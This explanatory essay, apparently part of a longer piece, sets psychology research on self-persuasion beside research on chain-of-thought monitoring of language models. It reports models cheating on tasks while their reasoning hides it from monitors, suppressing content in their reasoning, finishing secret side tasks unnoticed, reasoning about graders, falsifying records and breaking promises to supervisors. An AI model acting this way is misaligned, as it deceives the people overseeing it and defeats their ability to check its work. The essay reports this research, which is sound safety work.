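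The saying-is-believing effect requires people to write a message and lasts for at least two weeks, so a changed memory is the natural explanation. But the message cannot simply have overwritten the essay, because the students who heard that Armin had failed had already written their descriptions, and ten minutes later they recalled Michael without any reliable bias. They apparently still remembered enough of the original to set their own version aside once they had reason to doubt it. They may also have deliberately corrected for a bias they still had, which would produce the same averages. Wagner and Echterhoff argue that such biases often result from both how memory works and what people want.

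Wanting to persuade others may be enough on its own to change what people believe. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), by two of the three researchers who later studied the debaters, describes a laboratory experiment in which people bet on their own performance in an intelligence test. They became more confident when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. The researchers also manipulated confidence separately and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive. At the debating competitions, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, though this result was not quite reliable. People may therefore persuade themselves partly because it helps them make the impression they want, and not only as a side effect of preparation.

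Researchers could test this by asking some debaters for their estimates as soon as they learn their side. A gap at that point could not come from the 15 minutes of one-sided preparation or from debaters hearing or remembering their own speeches.

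## Tests of whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer

A similar question arises about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything in the conversation so far, including what the model has just written. Models often do better on hard questions if they first write out some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Users once had to ask for it with instructions such as "think step by step", but developers now train "reasoning models" to write it before they answer, as OpenAI explained in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

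*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended reading a model's written reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but warned that the reasoning might not stay informative. Its value depends on whether it produces the answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice chemistry question and mentions that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes three sentences of chemistry and answers B. The chemistry may have led the model to B, or the model may have chosen B because of the professor's opinion and written the chemistry only to justify it.

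### From computation to text, and from text to answer

A model does a great deal of internal calculation for each piece of text it writes. To find out whether the chemistry explains the answer, researchers have to examine two links:

- From computation to text: whether the text reflects the calculations inside the model, including any influence of the professor's opinion.
- From text to answer: whether the answer depends on the text, so that different reasoning would have led to a different answer.

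Either link can hold without the other. A model asked for 3 × 4 + 5 may calculate 17 internally and then write out the steps it used. The steps are accurate, but changing them would not change the answer. In the chemistry example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to write chemistry that favours B, and the model may then have answered B because of that chemistry. In that case, changing the chemistry would change the answer, but the text leaves out why the model favoured B.

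Researchers were already studying both links in 2023. As Jia and Mu (2026) recount in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues removed reasoning steps, or made models answer early, to test whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. Models have changed so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

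### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Many researchers therefore study monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), to include what people can learn from a model's actions and other evidence.

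Faithful reasoning is not always monitorable. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of accurate reasoning written in French, which is useless to a monitor that does not understand French. Reasoning that leaves out a step is not completely faithful, but a monitor may still be able to follow it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a model that omits the step 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication, which any reader who knows that fact can still follow.

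Emmons and colleagues measured two things that monitoring requires. Legibility is whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning, and coverage is whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They had another language model score both from 0 to 4, and checked that the scores fell when they scrambled the text or deleted steps. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged between 97 and nearly 100 per cent of the maximum for legibility, and between 95 and 99 per cent for coverage, on difficult questions they had answered correctly.

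High coverage does not show that a model used the reasoning it wrote, because a complete justification made up afterwards would also get the highest score. Emmons and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using only questions they thought were too hard for the models to solve without writing out their reasoning.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not reveal everything a monitor needs to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about which steps a model took from questions about why it gave a particular answer. A model may need to write out its calculations to solve a hard chemistry problem, but it doesn't have to write that it started from a professor's answer and worked backwards.

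### How far the methods used with people carry over

Three of the methods for studying people's private attitudes have rough equivalents for models.

| Method with people | Nearest method with models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting confidential thoughts | Reading reasoning that does not itself affect the model's reward in training | The answer still affects the reward, so training favours reasoning that leads to rewarded answers |
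| Asking again in private | Asking the same question without any sign of grading | The model need not remember its earlier answer, but training has already changed the model |
| The bogus pipeline (a fake lie detector) | Reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text | The readings are real, but researchers have to work out what they mean |

OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a private space where a model, like a person, can think without being punished for it. But it also notes that training in effect searches for the reasoning that best helps the model reach a highly rewarded answer. Ungraded reasoning is therefore a little like the confidential thoughts in the 1989 accountability experiment, which people may have written partly to prepare for the discussion.

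Asking again is in some ways easier with a model. Researchers can start a new conversation in which the model has no record of its earlier answer, so it can't be trying to stay consistent with it. They can also ask the same question dozens of times. But they cannot easily remove every sign of a test. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's finding that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. A model may think a question is graded even when it looks ungraded to the researchers, just as people behind partitions may still think the group can identify them.

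A more basic difference is that grading during training changes the model itself, by adjusting the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas an audience gives a person only a temporary motive. Cancelling the discussion removes that motive and leaves the person otherwise much the same. If a model learned to agree with professors because graders rewarded agreement, it may go on agreeing when nobody is grading. An answer that stays the same in private would then show that the habit is general, but not that the model reached the answer by weighing the chemistry. To see what grading contributed, researchers would need to compare the model with a version trained without grading.

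A model also might not have a settled private view. The same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and Guan and colleagues designed their tests to account for this. Suppose a model answers B in 9 of 30 runs when the prompt doesn't mention the professor, and in 24 of 30 when it does. The professor's opinion affects the answers, but there is no single hidden original answer. The closest thing to a private attitude is the pattern of answers without the professor's opinion. People's private answers vary too, as the studies of regression to the mean showed, but psychologists usually assume that those answers vary around an attitude the person holds.

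### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Researchers can do one thing with models that no experimenter can do with people, which is to rewrite a thought halfway through and see where it leads. Jia and Mu did this in a study published in September 2026. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three steps of written reasoning.
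2. They altered one step, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In mathematics problems they might change a 2 to a 7. In other problems they might insert a confident statement that a wrong answer was right.
3. They deleted everything after the altered step and made the model continue from there.
4. They compared the new answer with the original one.

Making the model continue from the altered reasoning matters because a model that receives it in a new message can work out the answer again from the question.

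Jia and Mu sorted the continuations into three groups. Some ignored the altered step and reached the right answer, some pointed out the mistake and corrected it, and some followed it to a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google.

| Type of question | Usual accuracy | Ignored the altered step | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
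| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma's answers usually did not follow the altered text on easy questions, but they did much more often on hard ones. A similar model from Meta showed the same pattern.

Jia and Mu had changed numbers only in the school mathematics problems, so the table alone can't show that difficulty was the reason. They therefore added the missing combinations. Changing the wording of school mathematics problems led to wrong answers 6.5 per cent of the time, while changing the numbers in difficult multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5 per cent of the time. Across all 28,584 continuations, they attributed 98.8 per cent of the explained variation in wrong answers to task difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of change.

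The 98.8 per cent figure is a share of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, so it does not mean that difficulty predicts 98.8 per cent of what a model will do. The type of change also mattered a good deal on some tasks. In multi-step arithmetic, changes of wording led to wrong answers at most about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for changes of number.

Some of the wrong answers may have had little to do with the content of the altered step. A model that barely answered a hard question correctly may get it wrong after almost any disturbance. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused words from the altered step more often than continuations that ignored the step, which suggests that its content played a part. But two people who checked a sample of hard-reasoning continuations that a simple rule had counted as following the mistake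 judged that 40 per cent had ignored it. Jia and Mu concluded that this did not change the direction of the trend.

The distinction between ignoring a mistake and correcting it is much less certain. Another language model did most of the sorting, and rewording its instructions changed the share of correct continuations it classified as ignoring the altered step from 4 to 89 per cent. The distinction matters because a model that corrects a mistake is using its written reasoning, while one that ignores it may not need the text at all. A third model, which had learned from a system trained specifically for reasoning, followed mistakes less often and seemed to correct them more. Its independence from the altered text may therefore be a result of checking its work, rather than a sign that its written reasoning had no effect on its answers.

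Jia and Mu say they tested only whether the text affected the answer. Their results do not show whether the text reflected the computation that produced it, so they do not support the conclusion that reasoning on easy tasks gives a monitor no information. If a model calculates 17 internally and then writes accurate steps, changing those steps will not change its answer, but a reader of the original steps would still learn how the model got it. All three models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the "hard" tasks were hard for these models.

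### Reading the model's activations

Researchers have to look inside the model to examine the link from its computation to its text. Jia and Mu trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from Gemma's activations whether it would ignore, correct or follow an altered step. The probes were right 99.9 per cent of the time with labels based mainly on keywords, but only 75.0 per cent of the time with more careful labels for the same activations. The keyword labels partly reflected which kind of change the researchers had made, so the probes could predict those labels partly by detecting the kind of change.

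Jia and Mu then tried to change Gemma's behaviour by pushing its activations in the directions the probes had identified. Pushing in a single direction had no effect in 11,556 attempts. Pushing in eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where Gemma would otherwise have followed the mistake. The probes had therefore detected something that accompanied the behaviour but did not reliably control it. Skin conductance had a similar limitation in the dissonance experiments, because it showed that people were aroused but not why.

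Unlike the bogus pipeline, a probe does not depend on its subject's expectations about what it will reveal. However, researchers have to train it on examples with known labels, and nobody has a reliable list of which answers a model reached by the reasoning it wrote. Circuit tracing, a method developed at Anthropic, follows the computation more closely. According to Jia and Mu, it can distinguish genuine calculation from after-the-fact justification, but it takes so much work that researchers have applied it only to individual examples.

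### OpenAI's tests and how it scores them

OpenAI's researchers avoid the problem of interpreting the computation by asking how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something that they can check. Guan and colleagues describe three types of test:

- Intervention tests add something to the question, such as a hint about the answer, and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model.
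- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to find signs of one of these routes when the model answers correctly.
- Outcome-property tests concern a feature of the result. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes all the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell this from the reasoning.

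*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes another intervention test, in which the instructions give a model a reason to answer wrongly deliberately. For example, they may include a warning that the model will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the warning influenced the answer.

The basic score multiplies two rates:

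score = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in 400. The monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 20 of the honest ones. It has caught 80 per cent of the cheating and cleared 95 per cent of the honest runs, so its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that never flags anything would be right in 80 per cent of the runs but would score zero. The score does not change just because one model cheats more often than another, which makes it easier to compare models.

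Researchers cannot see which individual answers a hint caused, so intervention tests need an extra calculation to estimate how many it caused. Researchers run each question many times with and without the hint and compare the answers. In the professor example, the model answered B in 80 per cent of runs with the professor's opinion and 30 per cent without it, so the opinion raised the rate of B answers by 50 percentage points. About 15 of the 24 B answers were therefore due to the opinion.

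As in the conformity experiments, chance variation can look like an effect. If a hint has no effect, about half of the questions will still seem to show a small one. Guan and colleagues found that during one training run the model had largely stopped responding to the instruction they were testing, and these chance effects made monitorability seem to fall. They now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to select questions on which the effect looks real, and calculate the score from the other 12.

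OpenAI found in 2025 that most reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The main exception was Scruples, a test in which someone suggests a wrong moral judgment to the model. Monitorability was very low on this test, which is the one most like a strategic attitude shift in people. Written reasoning thus seems to have been least informative about whether the model was agreeing in order to please, which is what experimenters most want to know about accountable people.

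OpenAI also asked models afterwards whether they had used the hint meaningfully. The monitor improved more when it could read the models' reasoning about this follow-up question than when it saw only their replies. The models apparently disclosed less in their replies to the user than in the reasoning they wrote beforehand.

A high score shows that the text is useful, but not that it produced the answer. A passing mention of the professor's name could let a monitor correctly infer that the model relied on the professor, even if the model would have given the same answer without writing it. A low score could mean either that the text lacks the information or that the monitor failed to understand it.

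### Solving problems without writing out the reasoning

If a model can solve a problem without writing, it doesn't need its written reasoning for that problem. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that the better a model learned to predict text in its initial training, the better it could reason without writing. Some changes to model design also improved this ability. Wang and colleagues called the ability an imperfect proxy for how well a model can be monitored through its written reasoning, but they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text.

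In December 2026 AISI published similar findings from its tests of new models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. No model that AISI had tested earlier could do this with problems that would take more than about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

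Developers have reported the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. It also cites Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models, although its reasoning was still readable and informative.

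Emmons and colleagues used questions hard enough to force a model to write out its reasoning, and Jia and Mu found that models followed their written reasoning mainly on such questions. As models improve, fewer questions will be hard enough. A 2025 finding that a model needed its written reasoning may therefore not hold for a model released a year later.

But a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use it. Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers mentally may prefer to work on paper, and a mistake on the paper will then lead to a wrong answer. AISI's result shows what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing, not how it arrives at an answer when it does write. To find that out, researchers would have to alter its written reasoning on the same problems, as Jia and Mu did with smaller models.

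Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which they would need to do to manage an impression there. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* describes tests in which models had to solve problems under restrictions, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the restrictions 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9 per cent in its final answers. In March 2026, OpenAI took such results as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Researchers told the models what to leave out in these tests, so the results don't show how often models do this without being asked.

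## What grading does to a model's written reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a program that tests code, a language model with a list of criteria, or a reward model, which has learned from people's choices to predict which responses they prefer. In one common method, the model tries each task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest:

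advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times and three of its solutions pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.375. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is 0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the passing attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the failing ones. This normally applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

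Grading can therefore affect the reasoning directly or indirectly. The effect is direct when the grader receives the reasoning, since its contents can then change the score. If the score depends only on the answer, the effect is indirect, because training still reinforces whatever reasoning came before the high-scoring answers.

Grading a model's written reasoning directly can improve how the model reasons, but it can also teach the model to hide its reasons. Suppose a model writes that it will answer B because a professor thinks so, and the grader takes off points. Training can raise the score by making the model rely on chemistry instead, or by making it leave out the sentence about the professor. A grader that looks only for that sentence will score both changes equally. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that under strong pressure of this kind a model's reasoning came to look harmless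 while its misbehaviour continued, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

### Effects of grading only the answer

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories, using a reward model that scored only the finished stories. The scores kept rising, but the model's results on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, also rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

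Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns rewarded in answers may carry over into the reasoning, because the reasoning is part of the text from which the model writes its answer. But the forum's name may instead have spread because thinking about the forum helped the model write the sort of story that the reward model scored highly. In that case, the reasoning had become more informative about how the model chose its stories. Deleting the forum's name from the reasoning and checking whether the stories' scores fell would help decide between the two explanations.

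A clearer problem arises when the reward itself is faulty. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks in which the highest-scoring answer was not what the prompt asked for:

- The prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it scored.
- The prompt asked the model to compare two responses that people had liked equally, but the model scored best by favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
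- The prompt asked for a correct program, but only programs that passed some tests and failed others scored.

They also trained copies of the same models with correct rewards. A monitor read the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The table shows averages for the three models. The monitor's score works much like the one in OpenAI's tests, so a monitor that flipped a coin would score about 0.25. The last two columns show results for a remedy that Yan and Hewitt tried.

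| Task | Answers that cheated | Monitor's score | Answers that cheated, with remedy | Monitor's score, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.21 | 78% | 0.47 |
| Comparing responses | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Programming | 62% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.25 |

Without the remedy, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating answers. In the word-limit task, the models could write three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In programming, some of the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor did only slightly better, and no better on the comparison task, where the reasoning seldom mentioned a preference for Gemini.

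In the paper's results, monitorability is better described as staying low than as getting worse, which is what the title implies. Cheating became common as the models learned to do it, but they did not start writing about it.

The reasoning still affected the answers. Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the word-limit task to the original model, which had never learned to exceed the limit. It exceeded the limit about as often with this reasoning as with reasoning that openly stated the aim, apparently because this reasoning listed so many topics to cover. But a monitor could not easily see from the reasoning that the model that wrote it was pursuing length.

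As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model look at a sample of scored answers and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training with this description in half of the prompts, but taught the model to produce the resulting reasoning without it. The monitor now flagged 85 per cent of the cheating answers, and some of the reasoning was blunt, such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The remedy did not stop the cheating, and it also made the monitor flag some models that had learned from correct rewards, especially in the comparison task.

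Indirect grading need not do harm when the reward is accurate, because a model that reasons about the stated task is then also reasoning about what earns points. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) even presents more monitorable reasoning as a by-product of training on answers that a program can check.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid grading reasoning directly, but in 2026 each disclosed that it had done so by mistake.

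Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the programs that calculate rewards in about 8 per cent of training episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are reward models trained on people's choices. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

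Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One of its tests gives some reassurance, because the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not storing information in the exact wording. But the test could not show whether the model had learned to leave something out.

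Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), and counted this as at least the second independent accident. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to its graders in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's graders had also seen its reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

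Redwood estimated that somebody could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8 per cent of examples contain reasoning, there is a more than 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of 100 random examples does. For the smaller error, the chance would have been below 1 per cent. Redwood also suggested that developers automatically change only the reasoning in an attempt and check whether its score changes.

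In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. In May, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had received the reasoning of models it had since released. It had discovered this by building a system to detect direct grading and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts.

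OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning) examines the two main pieces of evidence:

- Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not.
- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on its score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

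Redwood agreed that these tests would probably have revealed a large effect, but thought they could miss a rare but important one. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Out of every 100 million training attempts, 1.5 million would be affected and 1,500 would mention the wish. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning it, and the monitorability score would not change if the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

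The comparison between graders was also too coarse to rule this out. Graders that did not see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with a grader that did see it. Redwood thought it plausible that such graders would disagree 3 per cent of the time, so the test could not rule out that the reasoning affected 1 per cent of scores. If training involved ten trillion small pieces of text, which is Redwood's guess, then up to 1.5 billion of them (1 per cent of 1.5 per cent) would have been affected.

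OpenAI partly answered this by running several experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. It found that various properties of the reasoning did not change, and all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidents had. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but pointed out that other properties might change faster.

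Overall, Redwood said the investigation had removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. It estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident had taught them not to mention power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch a model reasoning through a harmful action, but researchers would have lost evidence that the model had such goals.

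Redwood's conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. Its staff told the reviewer that some of these possibilities were unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood wrote that the published evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing it selectively.

Redwood does not think accidents are the main cause of uninformative reasoning. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into writing than OpenAI's do, mostly because of indirect pressure. A model that does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answer may use the same careful style in both. Developers also train new models on text written by older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, and that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive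 to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If Greenblatt is right, a developer could prevent every accident and still get uninformative reasoning.

### Predicting when direct grading spoils the reasoning

Earlier experiments on direct grading had given mixed results. In some, models learned to hide what they were doing, while in others their reasoning stayed informative. Max Kaufmann, David Lindner and colleagues, whose 2026 work Yan and Hewitt cite, proposed a way to predict which will happen before training starts. They divide the reward into one part that depends only on the answer and another that depends only on the reasoning text, and ask how the two parts are related:

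- The rewards conflict if no reasoning text can both score well and describe the steps that the model needs for a high-scoring answer. A model is in this position if it earns points by exploiting faulty tests and loses points whenever its reasoning mentions them. Monitorability should fall.
- The rewards are independent, or "orthogonal", if some text can do both. A reward for reasoning in capital letters is an example, since a model can describe anything in capitals. Monitorability should stay the same.
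- The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model work in a way that also improves its answers. A reward for logically sound steps might do this. Monitorability should stay the same or improve.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions with a programming task and a task in which a model had to track a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply with conflicting rewards and stayed high with the others. Rewards can conflict even when they don't penalise particular content. In the coin task, a penalty for long reasoning led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret reliably, because the model still had to track the coins but no longer had room to do so clearly.

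This partly explains the mixed results, because some of the earlier experiments may have used rewards that did not conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that models learned much more slowly from conflicting rewards than from other rewards, so some experiments may have stopped before the reasoning changed. This second explanation weakens the theory somewhat unless researchers say beforehand how much training should be enough, because otherwise they can blame any failure to find damage on too little training.

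The theory also assumes that a model's reasoning is informative to begin with and that the model needs to write it. That assumption is less safe for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve fairly hard problems without writing anything. The theory does not cover every way things can go wrong, either. Yan and Hewitt did not reward the reasoning text, so the reward on the answer had nothing to conflict with, yet the reasoning still did not reveal the cheating.

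The theory suggests that the effect of the accidents depends less on the share of episodes affected than on which reasoning the graders rewarded. A program that checks whether a model filled in a form correctly may not use the reasoning in its score, even if it receives it. A preference model might give higher scores to reasoning that sounds helpful and harmless, which would work against honest descriptions of shortcuts. Anthropic has not said how many of the affected episodes involved preference models.

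### Models that anticipate their grader

A model can also learn to work out what a grader wants. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studied the model o3 during a stage of training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. In the paper, "metagaming" means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the situation the prompt describes. For example, a model facing an impossible programming task might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

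Such reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both safety and ability. The share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test that pressed the model to falsify records, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the share that discussed oversight grew.

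o3 wrote openly about graders, but Yan and Hewitt's models hardly did. A plausible reason is that o3 trained on many kinds of task and had to work out what would count as success in each. Yan and Hewitt's models practised one task with one fixed reward, so they could learn the rewarded behaviour as a habit that needed no thought.

After safety training, the released o3 showed less metagaming in one test and more in another. In the falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test that gave the model a reason to perform badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. OpenAI says the large drop in the falsification test could mean that the model learned to be honest for the right reasons, or that it still takes the grader into account without writing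 about it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a test that does not depend on what a model writes about its grader. Their study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, changes what the model believes and watches what it does:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on invented articles and textbooks which imply that graders reward a certain feature in computer code, such as a compact way of building lists, while some other authority prefers the alternative. The other authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.
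3. They train the second copy on documents that imply the reverse.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the feature.

grader gap = share of answers with the feature when the grader rewards it − share when the grader rewards the alternative

If the first copy uses the compact form in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 25 per cent, the gap is 45 points. The design needs the opposing authority. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might use the feature because it inferred that users liked it too, or because it had just read a lot about the feature.

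Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 saved at different points in the same kind of training. The grader gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero, so the late version was not simply more obedient to everyone.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. The documents implied either that graders rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the opposite. These beliefs had little effect on how often the early version kept its promise, but a large effect on how often the late version did. Following a judge's known preferences is at least superficially like a strategic attitude shift in people, although the model changed what it did and not just what it said it thought.

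Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit rewards. This version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Three other models had each been trained to please a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had been trained to please. Because even an ordinary model has a gap, the change over training is more informative than the size of any one gap.

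The o3 versions in this study had not yet had safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves. Running the test on the released model would help to show what the drop in the falsification test means. If the model's honesty no longer depends on what it believes about graders, the safety training probably worked as intended. Otherwise, the model only stopped writing about graders.

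### Controlling the reasoning on request

A model with information about its grader's preferences can tailor its written reasoning to them only if it can control that reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the 13 models tested in early 2026 followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. The reasoning often included a statement that the model was breaking the instruction, but the model kept breaking it.

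Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their rates of compliance slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they reasoned for longer. One small model's rate of compliance fell more than tenfold while it learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Indirect grading can therefore change a model's reasoning without making the model better at controlling it.

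Newer models make these results look less reassuring, and two developers have reported signs of the same improvement that the AI Security Institute found. Anwar and colleagues report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon can suppress information in its reasoning when told to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a secret side task and counted how often it finished the task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

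That increase is more likely due to Mythos Preview being a more capable model than to the accidental grading, since the same error had affected Opus 4.6, its immediate predecessor. Anthropic also notes that the side task appears in the prompt, which may make it harder for the model to keep out of its reasoning than an aim it already had.

Training can make a particular kind of sentence rarer in a model's reasoning, and so make the reasoning less informative, even if the model can't follow instructions about such sentences.

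### Whether grading can improve the reasoning

Direct grading has dangers, but it could also have benefits. People who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, and a suitable grader might similarly lead a model to reason better instead of just writing more acceptable text. In Kaufmann and colleagues' theory, aligned rewards are supposed to have this effect.

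Anwar and colleagues tried a reward that depends on the reasoning but does not favour any particular content. It measures how much a piece of reasoning helps to predict the answer that follows it. The model attempts a question several times, and the researchers calculate how likely its answer would be after each of its different pieces of reasoning:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after all the pieces of reasoning)

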